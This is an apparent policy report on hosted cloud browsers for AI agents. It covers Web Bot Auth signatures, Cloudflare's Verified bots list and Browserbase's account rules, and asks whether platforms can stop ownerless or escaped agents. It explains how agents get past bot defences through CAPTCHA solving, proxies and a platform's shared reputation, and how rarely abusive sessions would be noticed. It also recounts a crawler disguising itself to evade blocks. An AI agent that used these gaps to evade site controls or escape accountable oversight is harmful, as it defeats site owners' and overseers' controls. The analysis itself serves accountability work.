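# Hosted cloud browsers as shared infrastructure for approved and ownerless AI agents

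## What a hosted browser is and how its customers share a reputation

A hosted browser is a web browser that runs on a company's servers while a customer's program controls it over the network. Browserbase, Browser Use, Steel, Cloudflare, Amazon and OpenAI run such browsers, largely for AI agents. An AI agent is a program in which a language model works through a task step by step, such as finding a flight or filling in a form, without a person approving each click. In this report, a platform is a company that runs hosted browsers for customers.

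Website operators have long tried to keep automated visitors out, and bot-protection software still often blocks all of them by default. Sites are now starting to make exceptions for agents that come from a platform they recognise. This makes platforms important to the problem of AI agents that run with nobody responsible for them. Such an agent needs access to the web, which a platform can refuse to rent to it. But if the platform fails to notice the agent, it benefits at every website it visits from the good reputation that the platform's honest customers have built.

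### One session from start to finish

Browserbase's *Using a browser session* explains how to use a hosted browser. The customer's program requests a session from Browserbase using an API key, a secret string that identifies the customer's account. Browserbase starts a browser on its own machines and returns a connection address. The session normally ends if the program doesn't connect within five minutes. The program uses an automation library such as Playwright or Puppeteer to connect and send commands to open pages, click buttons, type into boxes and return text. If the customer is running an AI agent, a language model picks each command after looking at the current state of the page. When the program disconnects, Browserbase shuts the session down.

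Cloudflare and Hyperbrowser, another provider, document much the same sequence for their hosted browsers. All three providers accept the Chrome DevTools Protocol, a common set of commands for controlling a Chrome-type browser from outside, so a program that works with one probably needs little change to work with another.

The customer's program exchanges messages with the platform, and only the platform's browser exchanges messages with the website. The site therefore receives the platform's network address, not the customer's, and the details it receives about screen size, software version and graphics hardware describe the platform's machine. Cloudflare's *Anonymous credentials* (2025) describes a small agent that the company's engineers built to order a pepperoni pizza. The agent ran in a Cloudflare data centre away from the Austin office where they wanted the pizza, so they included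 the office's address in the instructions.

Browserbase also offers proxies, which are machines in data centres or on home internet connections that relay a customer's traffic. A site that receives this traffic may see the proxy's address instead of Browserbase's.

The platform can see much more of a session than the site can. Browserbase's tools show a session live, list its network requests and responses, and record it for replay. The company presents these tools as debugging aids for customers, so we cannot tell from them whether anyone at the platform looks at this data.

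### Why agents rent browsers

An agent doesn't need a hosted platform, since Chromium, the open-source browser underneath Google Chrome, is free and runs on a laptop. In AI Engineer's *Bringing agents onto the world wide web* (2026), a conference talk, Browserbase founder Paul Klein explained why customers rent browsers anyway. He began with people who had rushed to buy Mac minis to run an agent called OpenClaw at home. That works for one person, and a home internet connection also affects how often the agent meets a CAPTCHA, the puzzle that sites use to tell people from programs. It doesn't work for a business running thousands of agents. A business also needs every run to get the same page layout, because an agent that learned the desktop version of a site can fail on the mobile one, and it needs logs to diagnose failures. Klein said Browserbase runs millions of sessions a month.

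Customers of a hosted browser pay not only for running software but also for access to websites that might otherwise block them. Klein's list includes negotiating with bot-protection companies, which the platform does so that each customer does not have to. Browserbase's *Agent Auth & Identity* describes a browser called Verified, which those companies recognise as legitimate, and automatic CAPTCHA solving, which is on by default in every session. Amazon's cloud business, AWS, advertises a similar benefit for its own hosted browser in *Amazon Bedrock AgentCore Browser now reduces CAPTCHAs with Web Bot Auth (Preview)* (2025).

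### The evidence a website has to go on

Sites, or the bot-protection firms they hire, have traditionally judged visitors first by network address, a weak signal that is getting weaker. When Cloudflare first proposed a replacement in May 2025, it pointed out that several users may share a range of addresses and that the ranges change over time. Gaddamanugu writes on the AWS security blog that thousands of unrelated workloads share the same addresses on Amazon's AgentCore.

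A browser's fingerprint is the combination of browser, device and network details that makes it recognisable on a second visit. Browserbase says its partner, the company Fingerprint, analyses hundreds of these signals. An agent on improvised infrastructure looks like a new user every time because its device details and network origin keep changing. Browserbase's *Showing up on the web with agent identity* gives this as the reason the company stopped describing its product as "stealth" and started describing it as identity. Agents on a large platform have the opposite problem of looking too alike. Cloudflare engineers warn that agents running on the same software and hardware are harder to sort into honest and malicious.

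CAPTCHAs are less effective than they used to be. Klein said they work less well against agents than people assume. He has a commercial interest in saying so, but his product does solve them, usually within 30 seconds.

The remaining signal is behaviour, which covers how fast the requests come, what the visitor tries to do and how the cursor moves. Cloudflare has been shifting from one-off risk checks towards continuous assessment of this kind. Behaviour is the only signal in the group that depends mainly on whoever controls the browser and just a little on the platform. However, a site has to let a session begin before it can judge behaviour.

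When a site detects an attack, it usually blocks all further traffic from the same source. If that source is a hosted browser platform, the site also blocks the platform's honest customers.

### One signed request

Web Bot Auth lets automated services sign their web requests, so that a site can check cryptographically which service sent them. *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic* (Meunier and Major, 2026) sets out the current version. It is a September 2026 draft at the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops many of the internet's technical standards. Meunier works at Cloudflare and Major at Google.

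The method rests on a pair of keys. The platform keeps a private key secret and publishes the matching public key. Only the private key can produce a signature that the public key verifies. Suppose an agent tells a hosted browser to open a page at an online shop. Before the request leaves, the platform attaches three headers, which are lines of information that travel with a web request:

- `Signature-Agent` gives the web address under which the platform publishes its keys.
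- `Signature-Input` lists the parts of the request that the signature covers, the times at which it was made and will expire, a short code identifying the key, and a tag marking it as Web Bot Auth.
- `Signature` holds the signature itself.

The shop's server reads the first header and fetches the platform's key directory, a small file at a fixed location on the platform's domain. (After the first request it can use a stored copy.) It finds the key that matches the code, rebuilds the text the platform claims to have signed, and tests the signature against it. The result is either verified or invalid, or it is unverified if, for instance, the directory did not load.

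A bot-protection company usually checks the signatures. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Work's Cloud browser allowlisting*, its hosted browser signs every request and names chatgpt.com as the signer, and Akamai, Cloudflare, HUMAN and Vercel all verify the signatures automatically. AWS (2025) went further and set its web firewall to let verified AI agents through automatically. The standard is not quite settled, though. The September draft specifies a new format for `Signature-Agent`, but Cloudflare's checker accepts only the old one, according to its *Web Bot Auth* documentation.

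A successful check shows that someone holding the platform's key signed the message. Meunier and Major write that a valid signature "says nothing about who operates the Agent" and does not show that the agent is benign or that anyone authorised the request. A site visited by a hosted browser therefore learns which platform sent the request but nothing about the customer. Cloudflare's *Bot Information for Browserbase Verified*, a public directory entry, lists one key directory for all of Browserbase and labels the service an intermediary, meaning that many end users can control it.

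A signed request seems more like a hire car's number plate than the passport Browserbase compares it to. The plate reliably identifies the rental company, but only the company can say who had the car that day.

### Inherited reputation in numbers

Inherited reputation is the trust a website gives a session because of the platform it comes from, regardless of who controls the session. A small calculation with invented figures illustrates how much cover this can give.

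Say a site gains *v* from each legitimate session and loses *L* from each abusive one, and a share *p* of the platform's sessions are abusive. The site cannot tell them apart in advance, so it admits the whole platform or none of it. The average session is worth (1 − *p*)*v* − *pL* to the site, which is positive as long as

*p* < *v* / (*v* + *L*).

With *v* = $0.50 and *L* = $50, the threshold is 0.50/50.50, or 0.99%. Suppose a platform sends the site 1,000,000 sessions, of which 0.5% are abusive, and a new customer adds 2,000 more, all abusive. The abusive share rises to 7,000 out of 1,002,000, or about 0.70%. That is still below the threshold, so the site keeps admitting everyone, including the new customer.

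| Illustrative case | Sessions admitted | Abusive | Share | Site's net gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the new customer | 1,000,000 | 5,000 | 0.50% | $247,500 |
| New customer, shared identity | 1,002,000 | 7,000 | 0.70% | $147,500 |
| New customer, separate identifier, refused | 1,000,000 | 5,000 | 0.50% | $247,500 |

The newcomer costs the site $100,000, but the site should still accept the platform's traffic, because blocking it would forfeit the $147,500 net benefit the site still gets. The platform's good reputation can offset up to 4,950 extra abusive sessions before that net benefit turns negative. The site bears the losses up to that point, then blocks the whole platform, and honest customers lose 995,000 legitimate sessions.

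If each customer has a separate identifier, the site can apply its threshold to each one individually. All of the newcomer's sessions are abusive. The site can learn this only after some abuse has occurred, but if it refuses the customer after 20 bad sessions, its loss is limited to $1,000. To keep 2,000 abusive sessions under the threshold, the newcomer would need more than 200,000 legitimate sessions of its own.

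The model is crude because real sites can admit a platform to their public pages but block it at login, and they can monitor behaviour during a session. The result also depends heavily on *L*. If an abusive session costs a site $500, as it might at a bank, the threshold falls to 0.10% and the site never admits the platform in the example. A platform's reputation therefore gives its customers the most cover at sites where a single abusive session does modest harm.

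### Telling customers apart

The technical pieces for a separate identifier already exist. In an example from Meunier and Major's draft, a customer's agent signs a request with its own key and the remote browser then adds a second signature, so the site can check both. Cloudflare reported in October 2025 that Amazon wanted sites to receive signatures from individual AgentCore customers. At that point, according to PPC Land's *Cloudflare unveils registry format for bot and agent authentication*, AgentCore still signed with a single service key, and Amazon planned to switch once the protocol matured. Kernel, another hosted-browser company, gives customers a browser extension that signs requests with a public test key during testing and with the customer's own key after that.

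An identifier helps only if a customer cannot easily get a new one. Web Bot Auth does not prevent an agent from abandoning one signing address and setting up another, as the draft acknowledges, because the protocol is designed for honest clients that want sites to recognise them. Somebody has to limit new identities, and the platform is the obvious candidate because it opens the accounts.

There is also a privacy objection. Cloudflare's engineers argue in *Anonymous credentials* that extending Web Bot Auth from platforms to individual users would put those users at unacceptable risk. They would rather give each user a limited number of cryptographic tokens, for example 100 an hour, with the platform vouching that nobody gets more than their share. A site could then count requests without learning who made them. They hope such credentials will also let a site block a malicious user without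 identifying that user. However, the IETF's *Anonymous Bot Authentication* (2026), a July draft on the same idea, supports rate limits on a single bot but rules out deny lists and auditing. A rate limit would slow a bad agent without stopping it. The privacy objection is weaker for customers than for users, because many of a platform's customers are businesses, and a key that names a business need not name the people it serves.

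### Ownerless agents and the four conditions

An ownerless agent is an AI agent that no person or organisation directs or answers for. Its operator may have released it deliberately or abandoned it while its bills were still being paid, or it may have escaped from a test environment. It isn't necessarily abusive, but most of the usual remedies don't work because there is no one to warn or sue. With a sanctioned agent, by contrast, the site knows who operates it and has chosen to let it in.

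A site that weighs *v* against *L* when deciding whom to admit has no reason to turn away an ownerless agent that behaves well, even if every customer carries a separate identifier. The agent's sessions count as legitimate, and the site profits from them. If anyone stops such an agent before it does harm, it will probably have to be the platform.

That makes the platform a possible chokepoint. A chokepoint is a service that an actor needs and cannot easily replace, and whose operator can refuse to serve the actor if it can identify them. A hosted browser can work as a chokepoint only if four conditions hold.

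1. **The platform knows its customer.** This calls for customer vetting, meaning checks on a customer's identity or intended use before or during service. An API key shows only that somebody holds the key. A check at sign-up can also go stale, since a real person may open an account and later disappear while the agent carries on using it.

2. **The platform can see misuse.** Recordings and network logs make this technically possible. Somebody, or some program, still has to examine them, and a session that looks harmless alone may be one of thousands doing the same thing.

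3. **The platform can trace a site's complaint to one customer and cut that customer off.** The site can supply a time, a page and perhaps a signature, which the platform must match against its own session records. If the traffic came unsigned through a proxy, the site may not know which platform to complain to. Web Bot Auth has no mechanism for revoking a key quickly. A platform can delete the key from its directory and wait for stored copies to expire, but if it signs for everyone with one key, that stops all its customers at once. The cut-off has to happen at the account.

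4. **A refused customer has no close substitute.** As far as the software goes this condition looks weak, because the platforms accept the same commands and Chromium is free. Admission is harder to replace. An agent that loses a recognised platform and falls back on its own browser is once again an unknown visitor, with the CAPTCHAs and blocks that come with it. But if a second recognised platform will take it, the first one's refusal has cost it very little, however good that platform's checks were.

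## Cloudflare's list of recognised bots and its own browser service

Cloudflare, whose network sits in front of more than a fifth of web domains, keeps a public list of the bots and agents it recognises. It also runs its own hosted browser, Browser Run, so it judges other platforms while having its own customers to control.

### From signed agents to Verified bots

Cloudflare's original list of verified bots suited programs with one owner and one job, such as GPTBot, which fetches and indexes pages for OpenAI. Hosted browsers didn't fit, because their customers decide where they go. In August 2025 Cloudflare created a separate class for them called signed agents. Lee's *The age of agents* lists three criteria: an end user generally directs the agent, the platform signs its requests with Web Bot Auth, and the agent complies with Cloudflare's policy. The first four members were OpenAI's ChatGPT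 agent, the open-source agent Goose from the payments company Block, and two hosted-browser companies, Browserbase and Anchor Browser.

Browserbase said in its announcement that it would now be able to cryptographically "assert the good intentions of our customer's agents". But the signature identifies only the platform, so it can't establish what a customer's agent intends to do.

In 2025, Cloudflare classified two of its own products differently. Lee said Browser Rendering, since renamed Browser Run, did not qualify as a verified bot because customers controlled it. URL Scanner, which uses Browser Rendering to inspect web addresses, did qualify. Only Cloudflare's Radar team controls it, and it signs requests with its own key.

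Cloudflare's current policy, *Verified bots*, puts bots and agents in a single class. Any that pass are Verified, and Cloudflare then labels them "direct" or "intermediary". A direct bot has a single operator, and nobody else can send requests in its name. An intermediary is a service that many end users can control. Cloudflare now lists both Browser Run and Browserbase as Verified intermediaries. Browser Run could not be a verified bot in August 2025, but it is one now, even though customers still control it.

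The switch most likely dates from July 1, 2026. That day, Lee and Becker's *Your site, your rules* redefined Verified, introduced a single directory of bots and agents called BotBase, and described the trouble with intermediaries. Cloudflare's *Changelog* gives the same date for BotBase but has no entry for the end of signed agents. The web address that once held the signed-agent policy now opens the Verified bots page. Browser Run's directory entry still refers to a related crawler as a "Signed Agent".

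### Getting onto the list

An operator applies through a form in Cloudflare's dashboard. Laxman's *BotBase for Operators* describes the version that Cloudflare launched on August 28, 2026. The operator first ticks what the bot does from a list of 11 behaviours, which include indexing pages for search, acting as a person's agent, training models and checking out purchases. The operator then states whether the bot keeps nothing, an excerpt with a link, or enough to reproduce the page in full. In July, Cloudflare said that bots of the last kind could not be Verified. The operator also states whether the bot is direct or intermediary and how it proves its identity.

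To become Verified, the bot must identify itself honestly and not behave abusively. It can identify itself with a Web Bot Auth signature, a published list of network addresses with a stable browser name, or reverse DNS, which looks up the domain name registered for an address. It must keep to a reasonable request rate and obey robots.txt, the file in which a site states what automated visitors may fetch. Cloudflare must also not have seen it attacking sites or evading their owners' preferences.

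Until August 2026 a Cloudflare employee checked every application against an internal rubric. Yearly submissions had grown about sevenfold since 2023, so the company automated the process. Software now checks whether the bot duplicates an existing entry, whether its browser name is specific enough to identify it, and whether the claimed proof of identity works. A bot that passes can enter the directory right away. If something looks wrong, the software flags the problem and sends the application to a person. Operators can check the result in the dashboard and, if Cloudflare rejects them, read why and apply again.

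The automated checks that Laxman describes all concern identity, and none covers how an intermediary screens its customers. A platform that accepts anyone with an email address could therefore pass them as easily as one that inspects company records. BotBase covers all known bots, so entering the directory is not quite the same as becoming Verified, and Cloudflare may check more closely before it grants that label. But its published policy has no requirement about customer vetting either.

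Before July 2026, Cloudflare let the Verified bots on its list through by default. Now the Verified label only makes a bot eligible, and whether it gets through depends on the site owner's settings for its category. Cloudflare still blocks unverified bots by default. All customers, including those on the free plan, can allow or block Search, Agent and Training separately. Since September 15, 2026, new domains have blocked Agent and Training traffic by default on pages that carry ads. Lee and Becker reason that an ad suggests the owner wanted a person to see the page. A hosted browser doing tasks for somebody presumably counts as Agent traffic, so it would be blocked by default on those pages however well its platform behaves.

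Owners who want finer control can write their own security rules. Customers of Cloudflare's Enterprise Bot Management service can look up a bot in BotBase and copy its detection ID, the number Cloudflare's software uses to recognise it. Cloudflare's *BotBase* documentation describes the directory as a place to view bots, which owners can block through security rules or the traffic settings. A shop can use the ID to admit or refuse Browserbase as a whole, but not to admit some Browserbase customers and refuse others.

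### Trusting a platform without trusting its users

Cloudflare acknowledges this gap, which Lee and Becker call a matter of transitive trust. A site may trust a platform without having any reason to trust the customers that platform accepts. In their example, a site owner who trusts the payments company Stripe need not trust everyone who has added Stripe's tools to a weekend project.

The proposed remedy uses `Forwarded`, an existing standard internet header that lets a relay pass on information that would otherwise be lost. A platform would add a line such as `Forwarded: for="openai"` to a request, and could append how the operator intends to use the content. A site that admits OpenAI could then admit its requests whether they arrive directly or through several intermediaries.

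The example names a famous company, but a name nobody has heard of gives a site little to go on. The platform also fills in the header line itself. If its signature covers the header, nobody can change the name on the way, but the site still relies on the platform to have checked the name and vetted the customer before forwarding it.

The proposal has made little progress. Cloudflare's policy still describes it as an experiment. Cloudflare's *Automatic request headers* lists the headers that Browser Run attaches to every request, and the version of August 27, 2026, eight weeks after the proposal, does not include `Forwarded`. On November 5, the company was still defining the problem in *Agents aren’t humans (but they kinda are)* (2026). It attributed the problem to intermediaries that remove a server's view of the user, and announced a collaborative approach to solving it.

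Rijo (2026), in *Websites pay for nearly all 14 AI agent problems, Cloudflare argues*, reported on November 8 that sites can now use a Hashed User ID to act on a single account behind a shared agent. A hash is a code computed from other data, so a site can generally recognise the same account again without learning whose it is. Such a code could serve as the separate identifier in the earlier worked example. The site would still not know whether anyone is responsible for the account, and the code of an agent whose owner has disappeared would look like any other.

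Rijo also reported that a new coalition, whose members remain unnamed, is taking agent identity to the IETF. Several IETF groups discussed the subject at a November meeting in San Francisco, which included an exploratory session on tracing what agents do under delegation. After the meeting, Flanagan (2026) asked in *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?* why anyone wants to identify agents and what it would mean for the people they act for. A standard that all platforms follow therefore looks some way off.

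Lee and Becker concede a related problem, that transitive trust may not reach beyond users who can accept being identifiable, and that small sources of traffic need privacy. *Building an open Agentic Internet* (Galilee, Papper and Galloni) describes an alternative that Cloudflare is working on with Mozilla, Google, Microsoft and Shopify. A site that already knows the human behind a request, for instance from a login or past purchases, issues an anonymous token called a PACT, and the agent shows it to other sites. An ownerless agent could be refused a token because there is no human for the site to vouch for, but if it still holds its former owner's logins, a site could easily mistake it for that person and issue one.

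Cloudflare's scheme has no category for ownerless agents. Its definition of an intermediary assumes that an end user initiates each action, and its Agent category covers visits on behalf of a human. Galilee and colleagues write that every agent runs because a person or business is paying for what it does. That is probably true of nearly all agents today, but an abandoned agent whose bills are still being paid would carry the same intermediary label as the rest.

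### What removal would do to a platform

If a service breaches the policy, Cloudflare removes it from its global allowlist. When the service is a shared platform, all its customers' agents lose recognition at once and are grouped with the unverified bots that Cloudflare blocks by default. Lee and Becker consider the loss of trusted status a strong deterrent.

It is unclear what a platform's customer would have to do to cause this. Most of Cloudflare's examples of breaches concern the service itself, such as mixing other traffic into its network addresses or leaving security holes unpatched. One example is traffic that does not match the service's disclosed purpose, but the purpose of a general-purpose browser covers almost anything. The second bar does rule out attacks on sites, so Cloudflare could hold a platform responsible for a customer's attack. The policy does not specify how much abuse,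 or by how many customers, would be enough.

Cloudflare recently made the penalty heavier. It may now revoke Verified status for all of an organisation's bots if the organisation repeatedly breaks the policy, or if it follows the rules with one bot while breaking them with another. Cloudflare probably added this clause no earlier than late August 2026. An earlier version of its *Verified bots* lacks the clause, and in that version rejected applicants still had to contact support to learn the reason, a requirement Cloudflare changed on August 28.

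Whether the threat of removal from Cloudflare's list makes platforms police their customers depends mostly on whether they believe Cloudflare would carry it out. Suppose, using invented figures, that recognition by Cloudflare is worth $10 million a year to a platform, and that proper customer vetting would cost it $300,000 a year, including lost sign-ups. Vetting then pays for itself if it cuts the yearly chance of removal by at least three percentage points. If the platform puts that chance at 10% and vetting would halve it, vetting saves an expected $500,000 a year and is worth it. If the platform puts the chance at 1%, even perfect vetting saves only $100,000, which is less than it costs.

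A platform has good reasons to doubt that Cloudflare would remove it from the list. In the previous section's example, a site that dropped a whole platform because of one wholly abusive customer would have given up $147,500 in net benefit. Cloudflare would be deciding for millions of sites, many of whose owners want the platform's honest customers. Removal makes sense if abuse has become widespread on a platform or the company itself is dishonest. It is a poor way to deal with one bad account, and useless against an ownerless agent that sites have no complaint about.

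The one clear case of removal fits this pattern. In August 2025, Cloudflare's *Perplexity is using stealth, undeclared crawlers to evade website no-crawl directives* accused the AI search firm Perplexity of disguising its crawler. By Cloudflare's account, when a site blocked the declared crawler, Perplexity changed the browser name and the networks its requests came from, and kept crawling. Cloudflare took Perplexity off the verified list and added rules to detect the disguised traffic. But Perplexity was removed for its own crawling, and its removal did not punish large numbers of unrelated customers. No hosted-browser platform appears to have been removed. The threat of removal is therefore untested, though it may still have had some effect, since private warnings may have led platforms to drop customers without outsiders hearing of it.

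Cloudflare is building a milder penalty, which would be easier to use. On October 16, it announced in *Continuous accountability for Verified bots* (2026) that it would keep checking whether Verified bots obey robots.txt and slow down when a site replies that it is receiving too many requests. Rijo (2026) explains in *Cloudflare Verified bots face trust scores for ignoring site rules* that the results will place each bot in a "trust band". Cloudflare plans to publish the bands and later let site owners choose how low a bot's band can be before they treat it differently. The system already runs inside the company, but there is no date for the site owners' controls.

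A platform could drop a band without losing everything, which makes the pressure more believable. But a shared platform's single band would reflect all its customers combined. The abusive newcomer in the earlier example raised the platform's share of bad sessions only from 0.50% to 0.70%, which might not change its band. The two measures also mainly reflect how politely an agent behaves, so an agent that tests stolen card numbers slowly could score well on both.

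### Browser Run

Browser Run, Cloudflare's own hosted browser, marks every request, and customers cannot remove the marks. In this respect, Cloudflare's rules for Browser Run are stricter than anything it requires of others.

| What Browser Run sends | What it shows the site | Can the customer change it? |
|---|---|---|
| `User-Agent` | The browser name and version | Yes, except when crawling |
| `cf-brapi-request-id` or `cf-brapi-devtools` | A unique identifier for the request | No |
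| `cf-biso-devtools` | The request came from Cloudflare's browser infrastructure | No |
| `Signature-agent`, `Signature-input` and `Signature` | Browser Run signed the request | No |

The browser name in the first row is not enough to identify Browser Run. For simple jobs such as taking a screenshot, the default name is that of an ordinary copy of Chrome on Windows, and the customer can replace it with any other. Cloudflare advises sites to check the fixed headers and the signature instead of relying on the name.

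Cloudflare's bot-management service also gives each request a score from 1 to 99, where 1 means certainly automated. When Lee wrote in August 2025, Browser Run's requests always scored 1. Cloudflare does not exempt Browser Run from bot protection, so customers who want to use it to scan their own protected sites have to add a firewall rule to let it in.

Browsing and crawling have separate detection IDs. The first covers pages that a customer's program opens and controls, as well as quick jobs such as screenshots. The second covers the crawl service, which also has its own fixed browser name. A site owner who is happy for agents to place orders but doesn't want the whole catalogue copied can allow the first and block the second.

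This labelling prevents an agent on Browser Run from passing itself off as a person at a laptop, at least to a site that checks, and lets a site refuse all hosted browsers with one rule. A site could also quote the request identifier in a complaint to Cloudflare, which could presumably find the account responsible. However, Cloudflare presents the headers as a way to recognise Browser Run and does not describe such a procedure.

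As with any platform-wide signature, a site cannot learn anything about the customer from the headers. The identifiers belong to requests, so a site cannot rely on them to recognise a visitor it has previously turned away. How much Cloudflare knows about the person behind an account depends on its sign-up checks, which are separate from the labelling.

### Whether Cloudflare has become a gatekeeper

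Browserbase depends on Cloudflare for recognition while competing with it for customers. That alone would make some people uneasy about Cloudflare running the list, and the objection predates the current scheme. Nemethi (2025), in *Web Bot Auth, not for agents*, supports signed requests as the right basis for holding automated traffic to account, but objects to the approval process Cloudflare built on top of them. To get the "green light" that sites trust, an agent's operator had to apply to one company, meet its policy and send enough traffic, and Cloudflare removed entries that became inactive. Nemethi grants that this is sensible quality control for Cloudflare's paying customers. But it puts new and unusual agents at a disadvantage, and it benefits Cloudflare's business by making its network the best place to be recognised.

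Cloudflare replies that nobody has to use its list. Galilee and colleagues point out that Web Bot Auth and the related specifications are open standards that anyone can implement. They describe Cloudflare as "one option, not the whole stack" and say its own products get no privileged path. The treatment of Browser Run partly supports this, since a score of 1 and headers that customers can't remove give it no advantage. In the same post, however, they write that Cloudflare sits in the middle of all this by design.

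The more concrete part of the reply came in October 2025, when Cloudflare's *Beyond IP lists* proposed a format for registries, which are plain lists of the web addresses where agents publish their keys. Anyone can write a registry and host it on a public file server or send it as an email attachment. Cloudflare's engineers released a demonstration in which a web server loads several registries and accepts signatures from the agents on them. They also proposed a contact card for each agent, with the operator's name, an address for complaints and the expected request rate. The operator fills in the card, so each site has to decide whether to believe it.

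Registries resolve the objection for a site that runs its own server and is willing to choose a list. They help less when a site is behind Cloudflare and its owner never opens the settings, because Cloudflare's defaults apply there. According to PPC Land's *Cloudflare bot submissions grow 7 times since 2023 as review turns automatic* (2026), Cloudflare's classifications govern traffic only on the sites it protects, roughly a fifth of the web, and are only assertions elsewhere. That share is still large enough to give a hosted-browser company reason to care how Cloudflare classifies it.

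Spreading trust over dozens of registries would reduce gatekeeping but make ownerless agents harder to control. Platforms fear removal from Cloudflare's list because so many sites follow it. With many registries, a platform removed from one could point customers to sites that use another. However, an independent registry could list only platforms that check who their customers are, which Cloudflare's application form doesn't cover. The format already allows this, but somebody would have to inspect the platforms, and enough sites would have to use the list for platforms to care about being left off.

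## Browserbase's rules for customers with accounts

Cloudflare lets each platform decide which customers to accept. Browserbase lets almost anyone open an account on its cheaper plans, but it reserves its Verified browser, the one its bot-protection partners recognise, for customers who go through its sales team. The benefit an ownerless agent could get from an account therefore depends a good deal on the plan.

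### Opening an account

A new customer signs up with an email address or an existing Google or GitHub login. The free plan requires no credit card, according to Browserbase's *Plans*, and the only additional requirement for the Developer and Startup plans is payment.

| | Free | Developer | Startup | Scale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monthly price | $0 | $20 | $99 | Negotiated |
| Browsers at once | 3 | 25 | 100 | 250 or more |
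| Browser hours included | 1 | 100 | 500 | Negotiated |
| Longest session | 15 minutes | 6 hours | 6 hours | 6 hours or more |
| Proxies | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| CAPTCHA solving | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Verified browser | No | No | No | Yes |
| How to join | Sign up | Sign up and pay | Sign up and pay | Contact sales |

The plans up to Startup are price tiers. Browserbase's *Privacy Policy* (2024) lists the personal data the company collects, such as names, email addresses, payment details and IP addresses, but not identity documents. Banks usually check the identity of the people they issue cards to, so a card payment provides some indirect vetting. But Browserbase cannot tell from the payment whether the cardholder is the one using the account.

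The $20-a-month plan also includes automatic CAPTCHA solving. The free plan doesn't, so the default setting that turns it on in every session presumably applies only to paying customers. In *CAPTCHA solving*, Browserbase tells customers to use the feature only for work that both users and website owners authorise. It describes no check that a site's owner has agreed, although a CAPTCHA is usually a sign that the owner hasn't agreed to automated visits.

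Klein explained in *The Web Browser Is All You Need* (2025) that some customers solve CAPTCHAs on their own sites because they can't get their security teams to let their agents through. He called CAPTCHA solving a short-term measure until sites have a better way to authenticate agents.

### Verified browsers and the sales team

Customers must request a Verified browser by filling in a form or writing to Browserbase. They must also request Web Bot Auth, a separate beta feature. Browserbase does not appear to publish criteria for accepting either request.

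A salesperson negotiating a contract will normally learn the customer's name and what the customer wants to automate, and can refuse the sale. Browserbase can therefore check a customer's purpose, but its public documents don't commit it to doing so. They present Verified mainly as an upgrade. Browserbase tells customers who can't get past a block that Verified can help, and refers them to sales.

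The best evidence that the company does vet customers comes from Klein. In Latent Space's *Open Operator, Serverless Browsers and the Future of Computer-Using Agents*, a podcast interview from early 2025, he said there was "very little to no known abuse" because Browserbase looked carefully into who it worked with. At the time, it also restricted some types of CAPTCHA solving to certain plans so that it could learn what customers were doing.

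Browserbase then had about 20 employees and served hundreds of AI companies. By June 2025 it had 20,000 developer sign-ups, according to Sourcery's *Browserbase Raises $40M Series B to Power AI Agents & Vibe Coders*. A company that size could examine its largest customers closely, but hardly every developer who signed up. Klein was more specific about vetting suppliers, saying in the same interview that Browserbase audits the companies that sell it proxies and asks whether they obtain home internet connections ethically.

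An ownerless agent on a $20 plan would get a working browser, proxies and CAPTCHA solving. These help it get past a site's defences, but the plan doesn't include recognition by the partners. The agent would need access to a Scale account to benefit much from Browserbase's reputation.

### What the terms forbid

Browserbase's *Terms of Use*, dated August 1, 2025, ban unlawful use, exploiting minors, spam and impersonation. They also ban conduct that may harm Browserbase or its users or expose them to liability. Customers may not overload the platform, introduce viruses, break into its servers, mount a denial-of-service attack on it, or open several accounts to get around a plan's limits.

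No clause explicitly mentions attacks on other companies' websites or mass account creation there. The ban on unlawful use would cover an agent that tested stolen card numbers or guessed passwords. It may not cover an agent that opened thousands of accounts at a shop to collect welcome discounts, since that might break only the shop's own rules. Browserbase asks customers to review a site's terms and check its robots.txt file, but only as a best practice in its documentation.

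One clause bars customers from using "any robot, spider, or other automatic device" to access the platform, which includes Browserbase's services. Taken literally, this would exclude AI agents and ban the product's normal use, since customers' programs start the sessions. The clause is probably standard website wording that nobody adapted, and Browserbase could hardly rely on it to refuse agents.

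Browserbase requires a customer to be an individual of legal age, have a parent's permission, or be authorised to bind an organisation. An AI agent that signs up for itself cannot truthfully claim to meet any of these conditions. The customer's other obligations are of little use unless a person or organisation is behind the account. The customer is responsible for everything done through the account, may not share its password or transfer it without written permission, and must report unauthorised use. If a customer's conduct leads to a claim against Browserbase, the customer must cover the company's losses and legal fees.

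However, Browserbase can cut off an ownerless agent without proving any breach. It may suspend or terminate a customer's access "for any or no reason" and disable any username or password. Because its legal power to refuse service is so broad, the harder problem is identifying which account to close.

No clause in Browserbase's terms commits it to monitoring browser sessions. Browserbase states that it does not undertake to review material before users post it, and it disclaims liability for failing to act, but that clause was written for posted content and fits browser sessions poorly.

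### What Browserbase can see

A session recording can capture mouse movements, clicks, keystrokes and page views. Klein told an audience in 2025 that customers can turn recordings off when the data is sensitive. A customer who wants to hide their activity could presumably turn them off too, although network logs might remain.

Browserbase's terms allow it to store recordings for 30 days. Its plan tables list a data retention period of only seven days for the Free and Developer plans, but its pricing page, *Browser agent infrastructure that scales with you*, lists 30 days for Developer. Either period could be too short for a shop that learns of a fraudulent order only when the cardholder disputes the payment.

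The recordings are meant for debugging, but Browserbase's privacy policy also allows the company to use personal data for fraud protection and to detect and investigate prohibited activity. Browserbase doesn't say how often it looks for misuse, or whether it uses people or software to do so.

Human reviewers alone could check only a small share of sessions. WorkOS's *Paul Klein on collapsing the agent stack into one platform* (2026) gives Browserbase's count of browser sessions for March 2026 as 36,925,870, or about 1.2 million a day. If employees watched one randomly chosen session in every thousand for one minute each, the work would take about 615 hours a month, or roughly four full-time jobs. A customer running 2,000 abusive sessions would have about an 86% chance of having at least one in the sample, but the chance would be under 10% for a customer running 100.

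Software could check every session for patterns such as repeated sign-up forms or a long series of declined cards. Neither method would help much with an ownerless agent doing ordinary work, since a minute of its form-filling looks like anyone else's. Browserbase would need to know what the account is supposed to be doing to spot it.

### Trusting customers first

Browserbase's stated approach is to admit agents first and restrict them if they cause trouble. In *Billions of agents, one internet*, Klein and Casper (2025) propose that platforms, bot-protection companies and website owners trust agents but monitor them. If they detect abuse, the agent should automatically lose access, and website owners should be able to notify and restrict the agent's owner themselves. Casper works on identity and trust at Browserbase.

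This proposal is generous to new developers, who have no record to earn them trust in advance, and Klein and Casper want all developers to have equal opportunity. But an agent that does no visible harm never triggers the restriction, whether or not it has an owner. The proposal also assumes there is an owner to notify.

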